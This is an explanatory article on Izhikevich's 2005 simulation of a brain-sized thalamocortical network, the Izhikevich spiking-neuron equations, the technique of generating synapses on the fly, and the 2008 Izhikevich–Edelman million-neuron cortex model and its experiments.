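# Izhikevich's 2005 simulation of a brain-sized thalamocortical model

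## Spiking neurons and what it means to simulate a brain

On October 27, 2005, Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, finished a computer simulation of a network the size of a human brain, with 10^11 (a hundred billion) model nerve cells and almost 10^15 (a quadrillion) connections. One second of simulated activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, according to a notice from his website that Kulchenko quotes in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*.

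A nerve cell, or neuron, has a small voltage across its membrane, roughly −70 millivolts (mV) at rest. Signals from other neurons raise or lower that voltage. If it rises far enough, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that runs along a thin fibre, the axon, to the synapses, where the neuron meets other cells. Information crosses a synapse in only one direction (Modha, 2007), so each synapse has a sending ("pre-synaptic") and a receiving ("post-synaptic") neuron. A spike at an excitatory synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage and makes it more likely to fire, while a spike at an inhibitory synapse does the reverse.

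The cerebral cortex is the folded sheet of neurons, a few millimetres thick, that covers the mammalian brain. Beneath it lies the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin up to the cortex and receives many signals back. Modellers often treat the two as one thalamocortical system because of the loops between them. For example, in the model in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025), each thalamic cell takes input from nine cortical cells and projects back to the same nine. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* states that the human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^4 synapses each, for a total of about 10^15 synapses, the same number as in the 2005 simulation.

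### The Izhikevich neuron

A spiking neuron model is a set of equations that produces spikes at definite times in response to input. Izhikevich published the one that bears his name in *Simple model of spiking neurons* (2003). It has two variables:

v' = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u' = a(bv − u)

Here v is the membrane voltage in millivolts, I is the input current, and the prime marks a rate of change per millisecond. The recovery variable u combines the slower membrane processes that pull the voltage back down (potassium currents switching on, sodium currents switching off), so it enters the first equation with a minus sign. Musacchio (2024) explains in *Izhikevich model* that the constants 0.04, 5 and 140 come from fitting the start of the spike to recordings from cortical neurons, with v scaled to millivolts and time to milliseconds.

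Once a spike began, the equations alone would make v grow without limit, so the model includes a reset rule. When v reaches 30 mV, it drops to the value c, and u increases by d. The other two adjustable parameters are a, which sets how fast u changes, with a small a giving slow recovery, and b, which sets how strongly u follows the voltage between spikes. Different settings give different kinds of cell. For example, a higher c leaves the cell close to firing again after each spike, so it can fire several times in a quick burst until u has built up enough to end it.

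A regular-spiking cell, the commonest excitatory type in the cortex, has a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8. These are also the defaults in NEST's *izhikevich*, the manual page for the model in a widely used simulator. Start the cell at v = −65 and u = −13 and switch on a steady input of I = 10. The squared term is 0.04 × 4,225 = 169 and 5v is −325, so

v' = 169 − 325 + 140 + 13 + 10 = 7.

The voltage rises at 7 mV per millisecond. The recovery variable is momentarily constant, since u' = 0.02 × (−13 + 13) = 0. Without the input, the first sum would be −3 and the voltage would fall towards its resting value, which is −70 mV for these parameters.

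To compute how v and u change over time from such rates, a program can use the Euler method, which multiplies each rate by a short time step, adds the result to the old value, and repeats. With steps of 1 ms, the voltage goes from −65 to −58, then to about −50, −38 and −7, climbing faster each time as the squared term comes to dominate. The fifth step would carry it to 123 mV. Since this exceeds 30 mV, the program records a spike, resets v to −65 and adds 8 to u, which now stands at about −4.6. Repeating the first calculation with this new u gives a v' of −1.4. The voltage now falls although the input is unchanged, and the cell cannot fire again until u declines. This is how the model produces spike-frequency adaptation, the slowing of a cell's firing under constant input.

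The 30 mV in the reset rule is the peak of the spike, as Izhikevich (2004) stresses in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, although NEST's manual lists it as the "spike threshold". The actual threshold for firing is far lower, between −70 and −50 mV, and changes with u. A regular-spiking cell at rest fires only if a sudden input raises its voltage past about −55 mV. After a smaller input, the voltage returns to rest.

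### What the model costs and what it leaves out

The 2004 paper compared eleven neuron models by how many firing behaviours each could reproduce and how many floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) a computer needs to simulate one millisecond of each. The Izhikevich neuron needs 13 operations, while the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1,200. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, uses four equations and tens of parameters to describe how sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane. Computing a single spike with it once took eight hours on a hand-cranked calculator, according to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an Oxford technical report on what copying a brain into software would require.

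The ratio of about 92 comes from two factors of roughly equal size. First, each Hodgkin–Huxley step takes more arithmetic. The equations contain exponentials, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations each, and a step takes 120 operations in all, whereas the most complex term in the 2003 equations is a square. Second, the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs shorter steps. It has to trace the shape of every spike, which requires steps of 0.1 ms, while the reset rule lets the Izhikevich neuron skip most of the shape and use steps of 1 ms. The FitzHugh–Nagumo model, which also has two variables, shows the effect of step length. It takes nearly as few operations per step, 18, but it has no reset and needs steps of 0.25 ms, so it takes 72 operations per simulated millisecond.

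Some models need less computation. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its input and fires at a fixed voltage, takes about five operations. Izhikevich advised against using it for cortical simulations because it has only one variable and so cannot burst or adapt. He listed 20 behaviours, including steady firing, bursts, adaptation, delayed spikes, and the "rebound" spikes that some cells fire when inhibition ends. No single cell should show all 20, since some exclude each other, but a general-purpose model should be able to produce each of them under some setting.

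Sandberg and Bostrom counted from Izhikevich's chart that his neuron model reproduces 21 features and the Hodgkin–Huxley model 19. The chart lists 20 behaviours and also has columns for chaotic activity and biophysically meaningful parameters; the 21 is presumably the 20 behaviours plus chaos. The difference of two does not mean much, because Izhikevich wrote that the Hodgkin–Huxley model can show all 20 behaviours with tuned parameters, and he left a square empty wherever he had failed to find suitable values in a reasonable time.

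The figures for computation have a weakness too, because they assume time steps coarse enough to delay spikes, as in the worked example above. Solved exactly, the equations bring the voltage from −65 to 30 mV in about 3.1 ms, but the Euler method with 1 ms steps took 5 ms. The code published in 2003 updated v in half-millisecond steps, as NEST's manual describes, which brings the spike to 4 ms, still late. Whether an error of this size matters depends on the question, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought a brain emulation would probably need a time resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 ms to capture spike timing fully. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long used three numerical methods to work out how small the steps must be for accurate solutions in regular spiking. They concluded that the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models then need about the same amount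 of computation. The 92-fold reduction therefore applies to simulations that tolerate coarse timing, which may be a reasonable trade-off when the aim is to simulate the general activity of a very large network.

Izhikevich's 2003 equations do not represent the biological mechanism that produces a neuron's spikes. Johnson and Chartier (2018), in *Spike Neural Models Part II*, call the model realistic in its spike trains but not in its parameters. In a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a researcher can imitate a drug that blocks potassium channels by lowering the potassium conductance, which physiologists measure; the 2003 equations have no such parameter. In Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich*, Izhikevich said that an expert neurobiologist could not tell a real neuron's responses from a model neuron's responses to the same stimulus. Even if he is right, his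 claim concerns only the voltage trace of one cell under a given stimulus.

Real neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres that can do some computing before the signal reaches the cell body. The 13 operations cover only a single point that receives a current, without dendrites or synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that splitting the cell into compartments, each with its own voltage, would multiply the computation required by a thousand to ten thousand. Leaving out dendrites can change how a simulated cell behaves. One type of large cortical neuron switches from single spikes to bursts when input reaches its upper and lower dendrites at nearly the same time, and to reproduce this Whyte and colleagues had to attach a separate dendrite compartment to an Izhikevich neuron. Izhikevich's 2008 model also uses neurons with many compartments.

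### Stepping a network through time

To simulate a network, a program advances all the neurons together in small time steps and passes spikes between them. *Routing Brain Traffic Through the Von Neumann Bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual cycle on a machine with many processors. First, the processors exchange lists of the neurons that have just fired. Each processor then looks up which of its own neurons receive those spikes, reads the strength and delay of each synapse, and adds the effect to the target neuron's schedule of future input. Delays range from a fraction of a millisecond between neighbours to several milliseconds between brain regions. Finally, each processor uses its neurons' equations to update their states.

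Only that last stage involves the neuron equations, and for simple neuron models it takes less time than delivering the spikes. In *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) ran a test network in which every neuron had 11,250 incoming synapses and fired 7.6 times a second on average, so about 85,000 spikes arrived at each neuron per simulated second. Advancing an Izhikevich neuron through the same second takes 13,000 operations, fewer than one for every six arrivals, while each arrival takes several operations of its own and a memory access. A neuron's targets are scattered across the machine's memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Pronold and colleagues found that delivery was the slowest stage in networks from a few hundred thousand neurons up to billions, and when they halved the number of instructions it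 required, total simulation time fell by as much as 40%.

Storage is even more lopsided toward synapses. The 2003 paper's demonstration network had 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, and the version of its code by Sağtekin and Schmitt (2022), in *Example*, stores a connection strength for every possible pair. That takes a million numbers, compared with two thousand for the v and u of all the neurons. Larger simulations store only the connections that exist, but each neuron still has thousands. In NEST, a neuron takes up somewhat more than a kilobyte and a synapse a few tens of bytes, according to Pronold and colleagues. At 20 bytes each, 10,000 synapses fill 200 kilobytes, well over a hundred times the memory used by the neuron itself. According to a grant record on Grantome, the Neurosciences Institute's cluster of 30 computers, with two gigabytes of memory each, needed ten days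 to simulate an hour of activity in a million neurons and didn't have enough memory for larger models.

One way around the limit is to store no connections. If a fixed formula determines a neuron's targets, the program can recompute them each time the neuron fires and then discard them. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, point out that even a mouse brain has around 10^12 synapses, which would take several terabytes to store at one number each. They used this method to fit a model of macaque visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses onto a single graphics processor, where it ran up to 35% faster than it had on more than a thousand supercomputer nodes. The method saves memory by doing more arithmetic, but because the program discards each synapse after using it, it cannot keep changes that learning makes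 to synapses.

### Simulation and emulation

Everything so far concerns simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use that word for a model that has only some of the original's properties, and "emulation" for a one-to-one model that has all the relevant ones. They borrow the second term from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs. It copies the contents of the other machine's memory and the rules for processing them, but ignores the voltages in its circuits because those don't affect what the programs do. An emulated brain would have to stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. It would not have to match the original spike for spike, since noise alone would make their activity diverge.

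These definitions do not depend on a model's size. A network with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain is still a simulation if its wiring follows general statistics of the cortex rather than the connections of an actual brain. The word "relevant" is hard to apply because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron an emulation could leave out, as a computer emulator leaves out circuit voltages. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that reduced models like Izhikevich's might serve as shortcuts if the biophysics inside the cell turned out not to affect what the network responds to, such as the exact timing of spikes. They were more doubtful about dendrites, and considered it possible that a model treating the neuron as a single point could not reproduce what dendrites compute.

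## The 2005 run: one simulated second in 50 days

Izhikevich's 2005 model was a sheet of cortex 300 mm on each side, connected to three kinds of thalamic nuclei (clusters of neurons with a common role). Specific nuclei send signals to particular areas of the cortex, non-specific nuclei project more widely, and the reticular nucleus inhibits the other two. In the notice that Kulchenko quotes, Izhikevich reported alpha rhythms (about 10 cycles a second) and gamma rhythms (about 30 to 80), both of which neuroscientists record from living brains. He also reported moving clusters of neurons in "up" and "down" states. A neuron in an up-state has a voltage close to its firing threshold and spikes readily, while one in a down-state is silent.

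Izhikevich gave no firing rates, time step or comparison with recordings, and he seems never to have published a full paper on the run. Besides the notice, there is a short description by the Neurosciences Institute, which Gruber (2013) reproduces on his website, and a report in Texas Christian University's student newspaper, TCU 360, on a lecture Izhikevich gave there to about 30 people. The Institute's description cites only a 2005 conference abstract, "Spike timing dynamics in thalamocortical models", by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman. Izhikevich's 2009 abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain*, is about the one-million-neuron model that followed, not the 2005 run.

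Only the student newspaper, TCU 360, reported that the simulation covered one second and that the model had two hemispheres. In his notice, Izhikevich gave the speed, 50 days for each simulated second, but not the length of the simulated period. Neither the notice nor the Institute's description mentions two hemispheres, and a reporter's summary of a technical lecture is weak evidence for them. The one second is easier to believe, since even two would have taken more than three months.

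According to Grantome, the Institute's most realistic earlier model, from 2004, had 100,000 neurons, so the new one was a million times larger. Izhikevich told Xconomy that his 2003 neuron model had made a simulation of this size possible. But simple neuron equations mainly save computing time, and a network with 10^15 synapses also needs an enormous amount of memory.

### Generating connections on the fly

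According to TCU 360, the computers processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data. Storing the model's 10^15 synapses at 10 bytes each would take 10,000 terabytes. Ten bytes is a modest allowance, because identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits, nearly five bytes, and the rest has to hold the synapse's strength and delay. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* (Carvalho, Contassot-Vivier and colleagues, 2020) gives only about 100 terabytes for a bare map of which neurons connect to which in a human brain, but that is about one bit per synapse, too little to identify its target. Even 100 terabytes would have far exceeded the 60 gigabytes of total memory in the cluster described in the Institute's later grant record.

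Sandberg and Bostrom report that Izhikevich got around this by generating connections whenever the program needed them instead of storing them. His code is not on record, but the method relies on a standard pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random but are the same every time the formula starts from that seed.

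A toy version has 16 neurons, numbered 0 to 15, and the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16". When neuron 7 fires, the program starts from 7 and applies the rule three times to get the neuron's three targets, 6, 1 and 8. It delivers the spike to them and discards the numbers. The next time neuron 7 fires, the same arithmetic gives the same targets, so the neuron's connections are fixed even though no table stores them.

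The toy rule has a flaw. Neuron 6 starts one step further along the same sequence and gets 1, 8 and 11, so it shares two of its three targets with neuron 7. Real simulators need better generators, with much longer sequences, and may space out the seeds of similar neurons. The generator that Carvalho and colleagues chose accepts 2^64 seeds, about 10^19, which is plenty for 10^11 neurons. When a neuron fires, their program does the following:

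1. It computes a seed from the neuron's number and resets the generator to that seed.
2. It goes through the candidate targets in order and accepts each with probability r_s/r_c, where r_s is the number of targets still to choose and r_c is the number of candidates left. To choose two out of five, it accepts the first with probability 2/5. If it does, the second has a chance of 1/4, and otherwise 2/4. This always ends with exactly the right number of targets.
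3. It adds the spike's effect to each accepted neuron immediately, without writing down a list.

A synapse's properties can come from the same random sequence or depend only on the types of the two neurons it connects. In the second case, the amount of stored data grows with the number of neuron types but hardly at all with the number of neurons.

Step 2 draws a random number for every candidate. That is affordable with a million neurons, but with 10^11 candidates and 10^4 targets it would take ten million draws per connection. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) describes a faster method, which draws the gap between one target and the next. If each candidate is a target with probability p, a gap of k has probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), and a program can draw it from a single random number R between 0 and 1:

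k = ln R / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

With p = 10^−7, the gaps average ten million neurons, and about 10,000 draws produce all of a neuron's connections. The 2005 program must have used a shortcut like this, or a rule that limited the candidates to certain places.

The program still had to store each neuron's variables v and u. At 4 bytes per variable, these take 800 gigabytes for 10^11 neurons, more than 13 times the memory of the cluster in the grant record. Input that has not yet reached its neuron also takes up memory. If the program schedules it ahead at 4 bytes per neuron, each millisecond of delay adds 400 gigabytes. None of the surviving accounts explains where Izhikevich stored this data.

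The 800 gigabytes could plausibly have been stored on hard disks, though this is conjecture. Divided among 27 machines, they come to about 30 gigabytes each, which an ordinary disk of the time could hold. If the program used steps of 1 ms, each step took 72 minutes on average. Reading 30 gigabytes from a disk and writing them back at 50 megabytes per second takes about 20 minutes, which would have fit within each step.

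### Later uses of the method

Carvalho and colleagues trace the idea to Lytton and Stewart, who proposed it for rule-based artificial cells, and they credit Izhikevich and Edelman's 2008 paper with applying it to a spiking neuron model. That credit may belong to the 2005 run instead, because the 2008 model had synapses that learn, and a program has to store their strengths. Carvalho and colleagues also list the 2008 paper among simulations that used supercomputers with huge memory.

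Their own application was a model of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that Parkinson's disease affects. The model had more than a million Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, each with 504 targets, and was meant to run on a single computer. They wanted to compare healthy and diseased activity over short periods with fixed synapses, so they did not need to simulate learning.

Knight and Nowotny, who cite Izhikevich's web page, brought the method to graphics processors under the name "procedural connectivity". These processors do arithmetic very quickly, but their limited built-in memory is one of their most constraining features, according to *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*. Recomputing connections suits them well because it uses arithmetic to save memory.

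On other hardware, recomputing connections instead of storing them can make a simulation faster. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, used a machine with 432 reconfigurable chips to simulate a standard test network of about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. At 10 bytes each, the synapses would fill three gigabytes, but the chips have only about one gigabyte of fast memory in total. With procedural connectivity, which regenerates the synapses as they are needed, the network ran four times faster than real time. Delays in sending messages between chips kept it from running faster.

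In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built on-the-fly synapse generation into a simulator that has run 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They measured the memory savings in a smaller test that covered 0.78% of the brain's regions. A more compact index of the synapses cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%. By then, a supercomputer could have stored all 10^15 synapses in Izhikevich's 2005 model. At 10 bytes each, they would just fit in the roughly 10,600 terabytes of memory on the 18,432 nodes used for the full run.

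Simulators whose connections change during a run still store them. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) adds and removes synapses in GeNN, the simulator that Knight and Nowotny used, and keeps each neuron's targets in a row of a table. Measured wiring also needs to be stored, and *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) notes that models based on it would benefit from faster ways to load a complete wiring map from a file. Some developers store connections even for random networks. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) stores every synapse of the test network that Heittmann and colleagues used, so that its memory requirements are comparable with those of other simulators.

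Sandberg and Bostrom thought that generating the connections made the 2005 model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". They did not say why, but presumably a seed of a few bytes can replace a neuron's 10,000 connections only if almost any random set of connections will do. An emulation needs the particular connections of one brain, which no known formula would reproduce, and it needs synapses that change. An emulation with the same number of synapses would therefore have to store the 10,000 terabytes that Izhikevich avoided storing.

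### How realistic the model was

Sandberg and Bostrom list the model's connectivity as random. According to the Institute's description, in Gruber's copy, the model had the same anatomy as a detailed thalamocortical model with six cortical layers and 24 types of neuron, built from data on cat visual cortex. Both can be true, because anatomical data of this kind give the proportions in which cell types connect to each other, and a random rule can then pick the individual cells. The test network that Heittmann and colleagues used works this way, with eight groups of neurons and a connection probability for each pair of groups. If Izhikevich did the same, his model had the average circuit of a piece of cortex, but its individual connections did not correspond to any in a real brain.

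The phrase "the same anatomy" is less clear when applied to single neurons. Neurons in the detailed model had several compartments, while Sandberg and Bostrom describe those in the 2005 run simply as Izhikevich neurons. Single-point neurons seem more likely, because extra compartments would have multiplied the 800 gigabytes.

A bigger problem is that the model's 10^11 neurons are about six times as many as the human thalamocortical system has. In 2013, Izhikevich still described the model to Xconomy as roughly the size of the entire human brain, and 10^11 is close to the brain's total. But most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the head that the 2005 model did not include. Feng and colleagues assign about 16 billion of their 86 billion neurons to the cortex and the other 70 billion to the cerebellum and the rest of the brain. The thalamus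 is far too small to make up the difference between 16 billion and 10^11.

Izhikevich's stated area makes the mismatch worse. A sheet of 300 × 300 mm covers 90,000 mm², which puts 1.1 million neurons under each square millimetre. Heittmann and colleagues simulated the tissue under about one square millimetre of sensory cortex with 80,000 neurons. Density varies across the cortex, but even all 16 billion cortical neurons of a human brain, spread under Izhikevich's sheet, would give only about 180,000 per square millimetre. Perhaps each of the two hemispheres in TCU 360's report measured 300 × 300 mm. That would halve the density, but the total number of neurons would still be six times too high.

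This crowding affects how the network is wired. Heittmann and colleagues report that a cortical neuron typically has on the order of 10,000 synapses and connects to about one in ten of its neighbours. The 2005 model had 1.1 million neurons per square millimetre, so a neuron that used all its 10,000 synapses within the nearest square millimetre would still reach fewer than one in a hundred of the neurons there. Heittmann and colleagues also point out that changing a network's scale can alter the correlations between neurons while leaving average activity intact. They were discussing smaller networks, but an overcrowded one may have a similar problem. Rhythms are a form of correlated firing, so the density could well have influenced the results Izhikevich reported.

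The rhythms are weak evidence for the model's anatomy. One second contains about ten alpha cycles, which is enough to recognise a rhythm but not to check whether it grows and fades as it does in people. The first few cycles may also depend on how the simulation started. A much smaller network can produce the same rhythms. Izhikevich's 2003 paper showed episodes of alpha and gamma activity in 1,000 randomly connected neurons with no thalamus. The rhythms in the 2005 run do suggest that the network settled into a plausible kind of activity rather than falling silent or firing all at once.

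According to the Institute's description, the scaled-up model had no plasticity, so its synapses did not change with activity and it could not learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expected an emulation without synaptic change to be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. The omission probably made little difference to one second of spontaneous activity, since most learning builds up over longer periods.

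This slowness matters more to anyone who hopes to study intelligence with such a model. Izhikevich's notice ends with the question "Why did I do that?", and Kulchenko quotes no answer. Kulchenko commented that the run sounded like a great achievement, but that he had always been interested in modelling the "smallest, simplest, and slowest brain that exhibits intelligence". He wondered how many neurons and connections such a brain would have, which parts it could do without, and how much intelligence it would lose by being small and simple. He also asked how quickly it could be trained to do something useful, and which properties would have to be built in. The 2005 model could not help with the training question because its synapses could not learn, and even if they could, one simulated hour of training would have taken almost 500 years.

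## The 2008 model: experiments on a simulated cortex

The simulation that Izhikevich published in full is different and much smaller. In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) describe a network with one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. The 2005 run had 100,000 times as many neurons and about two million times as many synapses. The smaller model took a minute of computing for each simulated second, so Izhikevich and Edelman could run it with synaptic learning for an hour of simulated time and then repeat a run with one thing changed. In *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, Ramezanian-Panahi, Abrevaya and colleagues (2022) call the 2008 model the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex.

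### Anatomy from three species

Izhikevich and Edelman based the model's long-distance wiring on brain scans of two people, one of them Izhikevich himself. They placed the neurons on the folded surface of the cortex and connected its areas along the tracts traced from the scans. Diffusion tensor imaging (DTI) measures the direction in which water diffuses through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can trace the white matter, the bundles of long axons that link distant areas. Longer tracts had longer delays, up to 20 ms. DTI is too coarse to pick up small bundles, so the model lacks them.

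The model's local wiring is based on reconstructions of single neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex, which anatomists had used to work out which types connect in which layers. The model takes eight excitatory and nine inhibitory types of cortical neuron from these data and adds five thalamic types, for a total of 22. Every cortical area, including the frontal lobes, has essentially the same circuit. The authors adjusted the parameters of the Izhikevich neuron until each type responded to current as rat neurons do in a dish. The thalamus is the only structure below the cortex that they modelled, but they also simulated the effects of dopamine and acetylcholine, two chemicals that cells deep in the brain release across wide areas.

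The 2008 model had one million neurons, far too few for a human-sized cortex, so Izhikevich and Edelman cut all lengths to a quarter to bring the density of neurons closer to that of real animals. This made the model cortex 40 mm across. It still had only about a thousandth as many neurons per square millimetre as the human cortex, because the human cortex has about 16,000 times as many neurons and a fourfold cut in length reduces the surface only sixteenfold. The 2005 model, by contrast, had about six times too many. Each neuron in the 2008 model also had only about 500 synapses on average, a twentieth of the real number.

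Each neuron had one compartment for the cell body and others for its dendrites, with at most 40 synapses on each compartment. Every compartment followed its own copy of the Izhikevich equations, so a dendrite could fire its own spike. A single excitatory input usually raised the voltage by less than 10 mV in its compartment and by less than 1 mV in the cell body. But if three or four of the strongest synapses on one compartment were active together, they could trigger a dendritic spike, which might travel to the cell body and make the neuron fire. Input spread over several compartments was less effective.

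The synapses changed on two time scales. Over hundreds of milliseconds, repeated use weakens some kinds of synapse and strengthens others. To reproduce this, the model multiplies the strength of each synapse by a factor x, which follows

x' = (1 − x)/τ

and jumps to px whenever the sending neuron fires. With p = 0.5 and τ = 200 ms, for example, a spike halves x from its resting value of 1, and 200 ms later x has recovered to about 0.82. If p is greater than 1, the synapse becomes stronger for a while instead.

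Lasting changes in synaptic strength follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and so may have helped cause its spike, and grows weaker when the order is reversed. In this model, the rule depends on the receiving neuron's spike in the dendritic compartment, so a synapse can change even while the cell body stays silent. The change builds up slowly, at a rate that depends on dopamine, which the brain releases in response to reward. Inhibitory synapses in the model do not follow this rule.

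### A network that first fell silent

Without outside input, a network in which no neuron fires stays silent, so Izhikevich and Edelman started theirs with a few random spikes. The activity died out within the first second according to the paper's text, or within the first few seconds according to a figure caption. This happened regardless of the number of starting spikes, the initial strength of the synapses or the size of the network, which they varied up to ten million neurons.

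Real synapses occasionally release a little of their chemical signal without a spike. The authors added such releases at random, on average one per synapse per second, which gave each neuron about 500 small inputs a second, and let STDP change the connections. If they stopped the releases early, the activity faded, though it lasted longer when the releases had gone on for longer. When they stopped the releases after 30 simulated minutes, the network kept firing on its own. They ran it for another 30 minutes without the releases and used its final state as the starting point for most of their other experiments.

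Their explanation is that STDP favours connections that let neurons fire in a fixed sequence, each at its own moment, and that such sequences can keep reverberating through the network. This required more than 10,000 neurons. The result shows that a learning rule can turn a network that falls silent into one that sustains its own activity. Its implications for a living cortex, which always has noise and usually has sensory input, are less clear.

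The early silence also raises doubt about whether the 2005 network could sustain its own activity. This is an inference, because no surviving account describes how that activity began. The network's synapses could not learn, so STDP could not have tuned them, and Izhikevich could not have copied tuned strengths from a smaller network if his program regenerated each synapse from a formula. If he started the network with a few spikes, the one second he simulated may have been mostly the decay of that first burst, and the rhythms he reported might not have lasted. If he supplied random input throughout, the activity could have continued, but the rhythms would have depended partly on the input. It is also possible that a network with 10,000 synapses per neuron sustains itself even though one with 500 does not. One second of activity is too short to distinguish these possibilities.

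### One spike more or less

With the network running free of noise, Izhikevich and Edelman tested how much a single spike matters. They ran the model twice from the same state, but in one run they added one spike, in an excitatory neuron in the upper layers of the frontal cortex. The total electrical activity of the two runs looked alike at first and completely different after a few hundred milliseconds. The extra spike had caused some spikes and prevented others, until the firing of every neuron had changed. On average, the traces of total activity took 400 ms to move one standard deviation apart.

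Removing a spike had the same effect, and the neuron's location and type made no significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster, though the authors did not study this in detail. A single synaptic input to a cell body, a smaller disturbance than a spike, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

Izhikevich and Edelman wrote that it was not clear how to interpret this. One could conclude either that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only the statistics of firing do, or that every spike counts because each helps determine the brain's exact state. As evidence for the second view, they cited experiments in which people could feel the stimulation of a single touch fibre, and in which stimulating single neurons in a rat's cortex affected its responses in a detection task.

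The two readings are compatible because a spike can change everything that happens afterwards while leaving the average firing rates and rhythms as they were. The experiments on people and rats support a different conclusion from the simulation. To detect a stimulus, an animal needs a neuron to have a similar effect each time, whereas in a chaotic network the effect of an extra spike depends on what every other neuron is doing. The simulation's result also supports the view that a brain emulation need not match the original spike for spike.

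Ramezanian-Panahi and colleagues list this extreme sensitivity among the model's shortcomings. But it is a shortcoming only if real brains lack it. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that found chaotic spiking in the cortex and a study that suggests the opposite.

Pronold and colleagues also repeated the single-spike test in their own model of one hemisphere of the human cortex. It represents each of 34 areas by one square millimetre with the full number of neurons and synapses, for a total of 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses, or about 12,000 synapses per neuron. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells without dendrites, and random input stands in for the rest of the brain. They made one neuron in the primary visual cortex fire an extra spike and kept all the random numbers the same.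 Within 50 ms, neurons in every area had gained or lost a spike. The effect could spread this fast because a signal can get from any group of neurons in the model to any other in at most five steps.

The 50 ms figure from 2024 is the time until the first altered spike in each area, which, as Pronold and colleagues note, may not be visible in the activity of a whole population. Izhikevich and Edelman's 400 ms is the time the total activity took to change noticeably. The newer test therefore does not confirm the 400 ms, but it shows that sensitivity to one spike is not just a product of the 2008 model's sparse wiring or its lack of noise.

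### Rhythms, waves and slow fluctuations

The excitatory cells in the 2008 model typically fired two or three times a second. Basket cells, a fast-firing inhibitory type, averaged 7 or 8 spikes a second in most layers and more than 20 in layer 5. Izhikevich and Edelman found a similar distribution in recordings from living animals. Basket cells often fired at intervals of 20 to 25 ms, which produced local gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles a second. These rhythms were out of step, so they cancelled out when averaged over about a centimetre. Something similar may happen in people, since electrodes on the scalp pick up weaker gamma rhythms than electrodes inside the brain.

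Across the whole network, slower rhythms of 1 to 3 and about 10 cycles a second dominated, but individual regions differed. The areas for movement and touch had a strong rhythm of about 20 cycles a second, known as beta. Izhikevich and Edelman reasoned that the differences must come largely from the white matter, because every area had the same local circuit. The uniform circuit, otherwise a weakness of the model, served here as an experimental control. Shuffling the tracts to see whether the regional differences disappeared would have been a more direct test, but the article describes no such run. The argument also doesn't establish how much differences between local circuits contribute in a real brain.

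Later work supports the general idea that long-range connections shape cortical activity. *Building on models*, a perspective article on computational neuroscience, describes a model of the vision-related areas of macaque cortex. Interactions between these areas produced stronger slow fluctuations in spiking, as well as inter-area correlations similar to those in brain scans. A model of a single patch of cortex had not captured either effect. The researchers who built the macaque model had to adjust its connections slightly to get reasonable firing rates.

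Activity in the 2008 model also formed waves, which appeared and vanished at various places on the cortex. They were up to a centimetre across and travelled at about 0.1 metres per second. This is about as fast as waves in slices of cortex and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats, but slower than those in the motor areas of monkeys or the visual cortex of turtles. The model's shrunken anatomy complicates the comparison, because a centimetre is a quarter of the width of its cortex. If the measurements are at that reduced scale, the equivalent waves in a full-sized brain would be up to four centimetres across and move at about 0.4 metres per second.

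The last experiment examined much slower changes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. In people at rest, the signals from some groups of brain areas rise and fall together, while those from others change in the opposite direction. Izhikevich and Edelman calculated an fMRI signal for each point on the model cortex, kept the fluctuations that take between 10 and 100 seconds, and compared them with the signal from one region, the posterior cingulate. Some areas had signals that rose and fell with it, while others showed the opposite pattern. The resulting map resembled one that Fox and colleagues had published for people in 2005, though Izhikevich and Edelman do not report a measure of how closely.

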